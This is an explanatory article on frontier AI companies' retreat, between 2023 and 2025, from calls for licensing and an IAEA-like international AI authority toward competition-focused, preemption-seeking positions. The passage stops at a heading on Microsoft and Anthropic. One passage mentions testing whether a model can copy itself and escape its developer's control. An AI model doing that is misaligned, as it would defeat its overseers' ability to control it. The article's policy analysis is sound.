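# The 2025 retreat of frontier AI companies from calls for international oversight

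## What did the companies ask for in 2023?

In 2023 the heads of several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) asked governments to regulate their work. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. Within a week OpenAI proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems and restrict their use. By 2025 most of the leading companies were instead emphasizing competition with China in Washington, and calling for federal rules that would override state laws and for voluntary cooperation with the government. Some of them partly returned to international proposals in 2026. Frontier AI companies are the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, chiefly OpenAI, Google (with its laboratory Google DeepMind), Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and xAI.

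The companies asked for widely different things in 2023, so how far each one retreated depends on what it had first requested. A few terms help to tell the requests apart.

### Licences, inspectors and agencies

Licensing means that a developer needs a government permit to build or release certain models, and that the government can revoke the permit. In the United States, for example, no company may build or run a nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Inspection means that an outside authority examines a developer's systems, records or sites and has the right to demand access. Voluntary testing is not inspection in this sense, because the company can stop inviting the testers. An audit is narrower. It is an independent check on whether the developer has met a stated standard, and the auditor may be a private firm.

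A national regulator can use the courts and can fine a company or close it down, but it has little power over developers abroad. An international regulator has only the powers that states agree to give it, and it depends on those states for access to companies in their territory. It might regulate developers directly, or it might supervise governments, checking that each regulates its own developers properly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes the second approach, in a set of proposals that rely on control of computer chips. Governments would approve large models in advance, an International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the national regimes, and a state without a certified regime could not import advanced chips.

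The usual model for a global AI agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957 and reports to the United Nations. Its inspectors check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. They visit civilian nuclear sites, measure the material there, install cameras and seals, and compare the results with what the government has declared.

The IAEA has less power than its reputation suggests. It inspects under agreements that each state signs, so it can do little in a state that stops cooperating, as when North Korea expelled its inspectors at the end of 2002. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. National regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors, and the agency's safety standards are mostly advisory. It can report a breach to the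 UN Security Council, but it cannot impose fines or shut down a reactor.

Federal preemption is a domestic US matter. Congress can pass a law that displaces state laws on the same subject, which for AI would stop states from regulating some or all models. Preemption barely came up in the spring of 2023 but became a central demand in 2025.

### Altman before the Senate

Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, two months after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry, testified with him. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman makes his request tentatively at first and more firmly under questioning.

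Altman's opening statement suggested only that the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing for models above some threshold of capability. Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three concrete rules. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could withdraw the licence. He also proposed safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Finally, he called for audits by independent experts, so that the company or the agency would not be alone in deciding whether a model met the standards. When Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI models to nuclear plants and asked whether they should need a licence, Altman said yes. He also agreed that the agency should have the power to put a company out of business, an answer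 he did not repeat when he returned to the Senate in May 2025.

All of this concerned a national agency. International oversight came up because Senator Richard Durbin asked what a US regulator could do about AI systems from abroad. Marcus had already called for a global agency. Altman backed him, saying that the United States should act first but that "to be effective, we do need something global." He cited the IAEA as a precedent and admitted that the idea sounded naive. He thought the hardware made it workable, because competitive chips were scarce and the United States had power over the companies that mattered, so it could set standards that other countries would have to work with.

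Graham then objected that no world organisation would succeed without China, and Altman loosened his position. He replied that it "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization," so long as some standard or set of controls had global effect. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reports that he proposed "a U.S. or global agency." The "or" is fair, since at the hearing Altman pressed for an American licence and hoped that American standards would spread.

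Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, and not for the models of 2023. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line, Altman said Congress could set a limit on the amount of computing that goes into a model, which is easy to measure but would need adjusting as engineers need less of it for the same results. He preferred a line based on what a model can do, such as help create new biological agents or manipulate people's beliefs. That would be harder to define but, he thought, more accurate. He wanted to leave room for small companies, researchers and open-source projects, and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He rejected a six-month pause in training, which an open letter had demanded that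 spring, and argued for audits and safety standards instead.

When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman first answered that it might slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress." So in the same 2023 testimony in which he asked for licensing, Altman was already making the argument from competition that was so prominent in 2025, though he used it as a caution about how to regulate.

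Preemption came up only briefly. Senator Marsha Blackburn regretted that Congress had never passed a preemptive federal law on online privacy, and Marcus said that training separate models for Missouri and California would be costly. In his answers to the senators, Altman did not ask Congress to override the states.

Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. Others were warier. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which rules look strict but mainly burden small competitors. Senator Josh Hawley thought that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said an agency would be no match for the companies without its own money and scientists. These objections explain why a company could ask for a regulator and still expect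 to operate comfortably under it, though they don't prove that Altman's request was insincere.

### OpenAI's plan for superintelligence

Six days later, on 22 May, Altman and fellow founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever went much further on international oversight. Their short post, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), concerns systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI." They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They called for research on how to make such systems safe and made two proposals for governing them.

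One of the founders' proposals was coordination among the leading projects, which they said could happen in two ways. Major governments could set up a joint project that many of the existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how much capability at the frontier grew each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. The founders gave no figure or unit for this limit, and in 2023 there was no agreed scale for measuring a year's growth in capability. The limit is still the boldest idea in the post, because even a developer that passed every safety test would have to wait once it reached the limit.

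The founders also proposed an international authority, writing that the world was "likely to eventually need something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. It would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. Among other things, it could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit deployment, and set security requirements.

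OpenAI's proposed authority would have been much stronger than the real IAEA. The IAEA checks what states have declared, while OpenAI's authority could have told a company to hold back a product, which makes it closer to a licensing agency than to a nuclear inspectorate. In their post, the founders did not explain where this power would come from. They named no treaty or member states, did not mention China, and did not discuss what would happen to a country that refused to join.

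Their only suggestion for enforcement was to track computing power and energy use. To train a frontier model, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months in data centres that draw a large and steady supply of electricity, and few firms can supply the chips. Such data centres are much harder to hide than code. The weakness, which Altman had mentioned to Ossoff, is that a given capability needs less computing as methods improve. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cited estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. An authority that watched only the largest data centres might catch the first dangerous system but miss later ones that matched it with less computing, unless it kept lowering its threshold.

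The founders hedged the proposal with several conditions:

- Below a "significant capability threshold," companies and open-source projects would stay free of licences and audits, which the founders called burdensome.
- The systems of 2023 fell below the threshold. Their risks, in the founders' view, were in line with those of other internet technologies.
- The authority would come last. Companies would first adopt some of its likely requirements voluntarily, and individual countries would then put them into law.
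- It would deal with existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity, and leave it to each country to decide what an AI may say.

OpenAI never asked for a body that would bind it immediately, and the authority it proposed would not have covered any product it was then selling. In private, it was also lobbying that year for lighter European rules. Because it had promised so little for the near term, it could later drop the subject without breaking a commitment. But its request depended on how capable AI became, so by the founders' own reasoning it should have become more urgent as the models improved.

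### What the other companies wanted

The rest of the industry asked for less, at least internationally. Microsoft, in a governance blueprint it published that May, supported licences for highly capable models, and Google's position is harder to pin down. The fullest treatment of the subject with Google names on it is the July 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues. Three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI, and another was a contractor for OpenAI as well as a professor in Toronto; the others came from universities and research institutes. They described four kinds of institution:

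- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish what science knows about the risks and opportunities. It would have to keep politics out while working from a thin body of research.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards, help states to apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Standards take a long time to negotiate, and states would need a reason to accept them.
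- A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would develop or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it. In doing so it might also spread dangerous technology.
- An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power, on the model of the physics laboratory CERN. It might draw safety researchers away from the companies, and companies might refuse it access to their models.

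Only the Governance Organization resembles the authority OpenAI proposed, and Ho and colleagues were cautious about its powers. They described a range of monitoring options. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In the next, a body checks whether governments have adopted and enforced the standards, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. The most intrusive option is to detect and inspect large data centres, an idea they attributed to "some observers" and did not adopt. They warned that more intrusive monitoring makes it harder to get states to agree, because each fears that rivals will cheat or that inspectors will steal its secrets. They also suggested that states could encourage others to join by making access to chips or to AI itself conditional on membership, much as states close their airspace to flights from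 countries without aviation certification.

The paper did not set out Google's position. Ho and colleagues stated that they were not arguing that their grouping was the most promising one. Google DeepMind publicised the work in a post on its website, *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, but Ho (2023) wrote the post under his own name and presented the work as research that might contribute to a wider conversation. In the paper's acknowledgements, Ho and colleagues thank Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, among others, for discussion and input, which is evidence only that senior people knew of the paper.

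An October 2023 Guardian interview with the laboratory's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is better evidence of its attitude (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). Hassabis wanted to begin with a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN panel that assesses climate research. He hoped that an international research centre on AI safety would follow, and then "maybe," "one day," an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems. OpenAI's founders had also proposed a body like the IAEA, but Hassabis placed more steps before it and was even less committed to creating it.

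Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appeared before the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July. In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he did not propose an international agency. He feared that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. He asked the US government to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the finished models on company servers; to require new models to pass safety tests during training and again before release; and to fund research on testing, which he considered immature. He proposed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, as the overseer.

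A law that forbids release until a model passes its tests would work much like a licence, though Amodei did not use that word. He also testified, as Altman had not spelled out to the senators, that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome." He defended securing the supply chain on openly national grounds, arguing that keeping chips and models away from adversaries would give the United States room to impose strict rules on its own companies without losing its lead.

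Amodei did sign one international plan, which came from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI and later joined Microsoft. In September Suleyman had sounded much like Altman when he told Fortune (2023) that he wanted new international oversight institutions, and that letting an AI improve its own code should perhaps be "a licensed activity," like handling anthrax. His October plan was far milder. In the Financial Times article *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023), he and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in time for the British government's AI safety summit that November. They argued that lawmakers did not yet understand what they were being urged to regulate, and that an independent panel of scientists should first tell them what AI could do and where it was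 heading.

A longer version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, followed on 27 October with five more signatories, including Amodei. In it, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) wrote that the panel should avoid acquiring any regulatory or policymaking authority and should protect companies' intellectual property. They reasoned that a body without power would attract less political interference and that companies would share more with it. But if a developer declined to cooperate, the panel would have to fall back on public information, and it could not delay a release whatever it found. Suleyman and colleagues did present the panel as a start that might lead to further cooperation.

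Some companies did not ask for a global agency. IBM, which is not a frontier developer in the sense used here, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Montgomery told Graham that no new agency was needed, though she later conceded to Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine the need for a specialised one. Meta sent no witness to the May hearing and proposed no international regulator. In July it released its Llama 2 model for download, a practice that is hard to reconcile with licensing because a developer cannot recall a model once others have copies. Elon Musk announced xAI that same month, so the company had little policy record, although Musk had signed the letter calling for a pause.

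### The powers of OpenAI's proposed authority

Since OpenAI's founders described the strongest international body that any of these companies proposed in 2023, their list is the natural yardstick for later documents. The power to grant and withdraw licences is not on it; Altman had asked the Senate to give that to an American agency. Above the capability threshold, the international authority could:

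- inspect a developer's systems;
- require audits;
- test whether systems comply with safety standards;
- restrict how far a developer deploys a system;
- impose requirements on how securely a developer guards it;
- track computing power and energy use, as the means of finding the projects it covers;
- back a limit on the yearly growth of capability, if the leading developers agreed to one.

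## When did the message begin to change?

At the start of 2024, Altman was still asking for an international agency. By mid-January 2025, OpenAI was describing international regulation as a possible handicap for American companies. That statement came after Donald Trump's election but before he returned to the White House and before the Chinese company DeepSeek released the R1 model that alarmed investors.

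### From an agency to a coalition

On 13 February 2024, Altman spoke by video to the World Governments Summit in Dubai. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2024), he repeated his call for a body like the IAEA and said that companies such as his own should not be in charge of making the rules. He thought governments would need an action plan within a few years, "with real buy-in around the world." Gokulan (2024), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman proposes global oversight agency for AI*, reported that he wanted audits and safety measures before anyone deployed AGI or superintelligence. He also suggested that the United Arab Emirates was well placed to lead the discussions. This was polite to his Emirati audience but fits poorly with what he wrote five months later, when he divided the world into democratic and authoritarian camps.

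The idea of a coalition first appeared in May, alongside that of the agency. In an interview at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, Altman said he would like a coalition led by the United States but open to many countries. The transcript, Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), shows that he was answering a question about data centres and stressed that he was speaking for himself, not OpenAI. Members would build their own computing capacity and accept "rules of the club" for the most catastrophic harms, much as states do for nuclear material. He also hoped for an agreement with China on the most important safety issues.

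Within days, Altman was again calling for an international agency. DailyAI's *Sam Altman says international agency should monitor AI models* (2024) reports that he told the All-In podcast it should make sure the most powerful systems underwent reasonable safety testing. He preferred an agency to detailed legislation because he thought any rule written into law would be out of date in a year. But he was willing to limit oversight to models trained on computers costing $10 billion or even $100 billion, and he criticised American states for trying to regulate AI on their own.

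The emphasis changed more clearly on 25 July with Altman's Washington Post article, *Who will control the future of AI?* He wrote that AI's future would be either democratic or authoritarian and that there was "no third option." He called for a US-led coalition of like-minded countries. As part of this effort, he wanted American companies to protect their models and data from theft so that the coalition kept its lead, the country to build many more data centres and power plants, and Washington to settle its rules on exports and foreign investment. He also called for new ways to agree on global norms for developing and deploying AI, with a focus on safety and a role for poorer countries.

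For this last task, Altman recalled his earlier IAEA proposal and called it "just one potential model." He offered two others. One would link the safety institutes that countries such as Britain and Japan were setting up, and add an investment fund for countries that followed democratic AI protocols. The other was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit body that coordinates internet addresses, which the US government set up in 1998 and later made independent.

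Both alternatives are much weaker than the authority OpenAI's founders described in 2023. The safety institutes tested models with the developers' consent, and ICANN does not inspect anything. Altman's article did not mention audits, inspection or limits on deployment. He discussed security, which the founders had wanted an international authority to enforce, mainly as a way to stay ahead of rivals. He still wanted dialogue with China. But the founders had warned in 2023 about the technology itself, and by July 2024 Altman was mostly worried that the wrong government would control it.

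In an essay that October, Amodei, like Altman, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI and slow its adversaries' access to chips.

Altman also still supported government testing. In a September television interview quoted by Quartz, he said the government should work out how to test AI systems for safety, as it does aircraft and new medicines, and that this was already happening. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models before release. But either company could have ended its agreement, whereas an airline can't fly an uncertified aircraft.

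### California's SB 1047

While Altman was writing about coalitions, California was close to passing a law on the risks he had described to the Senate. State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million, as well as expensive modifications of such models. It dealt with "critical harms," such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. A developer would have had to:

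- secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely, before training began;
- write and follow a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous capabilities, and publish it with only the sensitive parts removed;
- withhold the model from the public if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General, who could sue.

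The bill required less than Altman had requested in 2023. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), which supported the bill, pointed out that it contained no licensing regime, did not require companies to get an agency's permission to train or release a model, and relied on companies to assess their own risks. Of Altman's three proposals to Senator Kennedy, the bill included independent audits and a version of safety testing but left out the licence, which was the most burdensome.

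Most of the industry still opposed the bill. As early as March, a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told state senators that the federal government was already dealing with the issue and that the bill would add to a fragmented set of rules (CalChamber, 2024). The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Meta, Google and Microsoft all sent lawmakers long letters. Meta complained about having to meet standards that did not yet exist and about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers," according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. This was consistent with its position in 2023, when it had not asked for licences and was giving its models away. Opposing the bill was more of a departure for Microsoft, which had supported licences in its 2023 blueprint.

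OpenAI objected to the bill on 21 August, a week before the final votes. In a letter signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Kwon wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle. He argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, while federal rules would help the United States compete with China and lead the development of global standards. He left narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, to the states.

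Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to giving enforcement to California's Attorney General and a new state board but did not argue that the safety protocols or audits were bad in themselves. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, were "disappointed but not surprised," according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*.

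In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom the same day, Anthropic took a different view. Amodei, who signed the letter (2024), thought the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs," though he was not certain. He particularly liked that companies would have to publish safety plans and be honest about whether they followed them. But Anthropic had also helped to weaken the bill. It had objected to a proposed state division that would issue detailed guidance, and to enforcement before any harm had occurred, and legislators removed the division and narrowed the enforcement. In 2023 Amodei had told the Senate that models should have to pass tests before release, but he now thought prescriptive rules were premature and suggested they might make sense in two or three years. Anthropic, too, was asking for less domestic regulation than it had a year earlier, though it would still accept a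 binding law.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been covered by the bill, wrote on X on 26 August that California should probably pass it, and called this a tough decision. The legislature finished passing the bill on 29 August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, when smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a system was used in risky settings. He did not accept OpenAI's main argument, rejecting the view that California had no role in regulating risks to national security, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act.

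### Waiting for Congress

The case for federal rules is reasonable. The harm from biological weapons can cross state borders, and the officials with access to secret intelligence about them work in Washington. Federal rules are also compatible with Altman's 2023 request to the Senate for a national agency. But the case is a reason to reject a state bill only if there is a federal law to take its place.

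The federal measures Kwon listed were much lighter than SB 1047. He cited the voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House, and bills in Congress to give the US AI Safety Institute a legal basis, widen access to research computing and fund AI education. None of these would have made a developer publish a safety plan or submit to an audit. The strongest item on his list was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of very large models to report their safety tests to the government, but a later president could revoke it without Congress.

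Altman had doubts about whether Congress would act. At Brookings in May, he had said it was "not clear to me what the path to getting something enacted" looked like. Amodei shared this doubt and concluded that California should go ahead because Congress might not act in time, while OpenAI concluded that California should wait. In practice, waiting meant that the most serious risks would for the time being be subject only to voluntary measures and one executive order. Two years later, Altman told Axios that after his 2023 testimony he had expected Congress to pass a basic framework, and that it never had (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)).

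Still, OpenAI was asking one state to hold back. It had not yet asked Congress to override all fifty.

### January 2025

The message began to change on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration, when OpenAI published *AI in America* (2025), which it called its Economic Blueprint. The document opens by comparing AI to the early car industry, which Britain supposedly stunted by requiring a person with a flag to walk ahead of each vehicle. OpenAI described AI as a race that "America can and must win" and warned that $175 billion of investment would go to Chinese-backed projects if the United States did not attract it.

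OpenAI's Blueprint proposed that developers could choose to work with federal agencies to design tests, try out their models and exchange information about threats. In return, the federal government would exempt them from state rules on the same kinds of risk. *Star-Spangled AI*, a critique published that week by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, slightly overstated the proposal by describing it as total preemption of state safety rules and a rejection of government oversight. OpenAI limited the exemption to risks that national security agencies would handle, and it wanted those agencies involved in testing. But SB 1047 had addressed those same risks, and a company could decline testing if it gave up the exemption.

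Abroad, OpenAI wanted a US-led coalition to work towards shared safety standards. It also proposed a "Compact for AI" in which allies would pool capital and supply chains, agree on some common security standards, and eventually compete with China's alliances. It wanted Washington to ensure that other countries and international bodies respected American standards, and it wanted frontier models to go to allies but not adversaries. OpenAI presented the coalition as one alternative to a "growing patchwork of state and international regulations" that might hold American companies back. It no longer mentioned the IAEA even as one option among several. It described China only as a competitor and did not mention the dialogue Altman had recommended in July.

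On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's order, including the reporting duty that had been the strongest part of OpenAI's case for leaving safety to the federal government. The next day Altman joined him at the White House to announce Stargate, a project to build data centres with partners including SoftBank and Oracle. OpenAI (2025) later described the commitment as $500 billion and 10 gigawatts of capacity. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI action plan and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI. In March, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, quoted that sentence at the top of the company's submission on the plan.

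DeepSeek had released R1 on 20 January as well. The model came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. DeepSeek soon became a standard example in American policy arguments. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*, for instance, cited it as a sign that China was catching up and that the United States could not risk restrictive state laws.

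OpenAI had been making the argument from competition in much the same words since July 2024, before R1 made it more vivid. The preference for federal over state rules was also at least eight months old by then, and other companies shared it. In January, OpenAI explicitly proposed trading voluntary testing for preemption of state rules, and treated foreign regulation as a burden for Washington to reduce. The omission of an IAEA-like agency from its economic plan was also new, though it is weaker evidence than a rejection would be. The fight over SB 1047 shows that Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed a binding state law, but reveals little about what they would have accepted from an international body.

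## How did the companies respond to the Paris summit?

France, with India as co-chair, held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. It was the third in a series of international summits on AI, and dozens of governments attended. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic did not ask for an international regulator. OpenAI and Google talked mostly about economic opportunity, Microsoft supported several voluntary international schemes, and Anthropic's Amodei complained that the governments had wasted the occasion.

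### From safety to "action"

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was about the dangers of the most advanced models. Britain limited attendance to about 100 people. The United States and China both signed a declaration on those dangers, and several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

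France wanted a different kind of event. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington research organisation CSIS, "action" largely meant getting people to use AI. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries discussed investment, culture, jobs, the environment and access for poorer countries, and France announced €109 billion in investment commitments.

This change of agenda began before Trump's election. In July 2024, Pouget noted in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France was giving less priority to the risks of frontier systems and more to openness and innovation. Executives who spoke about growth in Paris were therefore partly keeping to the host's theme. Companies had also helped prepare for the summit. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier described a working group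 in which seven technology companies met with 29 states and various other organisations for seven months.

### Vance's speech

On the second day, Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety. He said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off."

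Vance called for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it, and invited other countries to follow the American approach. The foreign rules he complained about were European laws on online content and privacy, and he said America would not accept governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Near the end, he said safety concerns did not all "go out the window," but that "focus matters."

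He also questioned the motives of companies that ask for regulation, arguing that those demanding the most aggressive rules very often already have an advantage in the market. He said that "when a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations," governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Marcus and Hawley had voiced much the same suspicion at the 2023 Senate hearing. By February 2025, though, the largest companies were no longer asking for much regulation, and Anthropic, which still wanted some binding rules, was much smaller than Google, Microsoft or Meta.

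### The declaration that two governments would not sign

The summit ended with a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The text that the Prime Minister of Canada published lists 58 states, including China, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. They agreed on six priorities:

- wider access to AI;
- AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy;
- innovation without excessive concentration of the market;
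- good effects on jobs;
- environmental sustainability;
- better coordination of international governance.

They also announced a platform for public-interest AI projects and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

The signatories said little about safety, the main subject of the earlier summits. They praised Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity." They did not mention biological weapons or loss of control over AI systems. They reaffirmed their support for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI at the United Nations, but neither would have authority over developers. The declaration was not binding, and it gave no international body any of the powers that OpenAI's founders had proposed for one in 2023.

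The US government declined to say why it did not sign, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reported that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to diversity, inclusivity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the objection to diversity language as widespread speculation. Vance's speech is good evidence of the administration's views on regulation, but it was not an official explanation.

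A British government spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the declaration but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Twycross (2025), a government minister, gave the same reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, and noted that Britain had signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

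Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, but Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC that it was hard to tell what in the text the government disagreed with. A trade body for British AI companies welcomed the refusal partly because it left room to work closely with American partners. Still, Britain said it wanted more on security, a position closer to Amodei's than to Vance's. Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

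### The promise made in Seoul

The Paris summit was also the deadline for safety frameworks that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, had promised to publish when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each framework would explain how the company assessed severe risks, what level of risk it considered intolerable, and how it would stay below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

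This resembles the power to restrict deployment that OpenAI's founders wanted to give an international authority. But each company chose its own threshold and decided whether its models had crossed it, and no outsider had a right to check.

All six companies had published a framework, or a draft of one, by the time of the summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had done so in 2023, before they made the promise, and Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul meeting. Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the week before Paris. xAI did little more than formally meet the deadline. It released only a draft, on the summit's first day, and the draft applied to future models, not to those the company was already developing.

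In a progress report posted on 7 February, OpenAI (2025) listed safety reports on five of its models and tests of two of them by the American and British safety institutes, and promised to keep honouring its voluntary commitments. It also called itself a signatory of the Bletchley Declaration, which only governments had signed. According to CSIS, none of the companies presented its safety framework at the summit, and they talked about innovation and new products instead.

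### OpenAI and Google on opportunity

OpenAI's post opened with economic growth, and Altman spent the days before the summit urging Europe to regulate less. "We must allow innovators to innovate, builders to build and developers to develop," he wrote in the French newspaper Le Monde, as quoted by Business Day (2025). He accepted that different regulatory regimes had benefits but warned of the economic effects, and said OpenAI wanted to release its products in Europe as quickly as elsewhere (Dawn's *Altman warns regulation may retard AI growth in Europe* (2025)).

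These remarks matter because the EU's AI Act was the closest thing to binding international oversight that existed. Twenty-seven states had agreed to a law that would allow the European Commission, from August 2026, to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and restrict their availability in Europe. Altman did not call for its repeal, and he was not alone in wanting less regulation. *At the Paris AI summit, the tech world asks* (Walt, 2025) reported that Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, both promised at the summit to simplify the rules. But in 2023 Altman had wanted an international body with similar powers, at least for far more capable systems, and he was now mainly concerned with the cost of the one being set up.

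After Vance's speech, Altman told the conference that the vice president had "said a lot of things that I really liked." According to Fox News (2025), he gave the example of the scale of the economic opportunity, which Vance had compared to lightning in a bottle. Altman did not endorse Vance's attack on regulation. He also did not mention Vance's remarks about incumbents who ask for safety rules, although they fairly described his own appearance before the Senate.

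Lehane held a briefing for OpenAI the same day. He said that only the United States and "the CCP-led China" could build AI at scale, and that the question was whether the "global rails" on which everyone else's AI ran would be democratic or authoritarian, since one of the two countries would lay them. *OpenAI pivots to provider of ‘democratic AI’ in face of ‘autocratic AI’* (Hersey, 2025) reports that he also praised Vance for linking productivity to prosperity and freedom. An OpenAI spokesperson added that the company would probably offer its government services first to close partners such as NATO members. In July 2024 Altman had described a coalition that would negotiate common norms as well as compete, but in Lehane's account other countries were mostly customers choosing between American and Chinese technology.

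Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had spoken the day before. Most of his speech was about what AI could do for science, health and public services. On policy, he asked governments to rely on existing laws and fill the gaps, to address risks without holding back innovation, and to align their rules across countries (Pichai, 2025, *The AI Action Summit*). The last request was international, but it was for uniform rules, which save money for a company that sells in a hundred countries whether they are strict or lax. Pichai did not suggest that any international body should enforce the rules.

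The risks he named were inaccurate answers, deepfakes, changes to work, energy use and unequal access. He said "the biggest risk could be missing out." Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was in the audience and continued to call for international institutions in 2025.

### Microsoft and Anthropic

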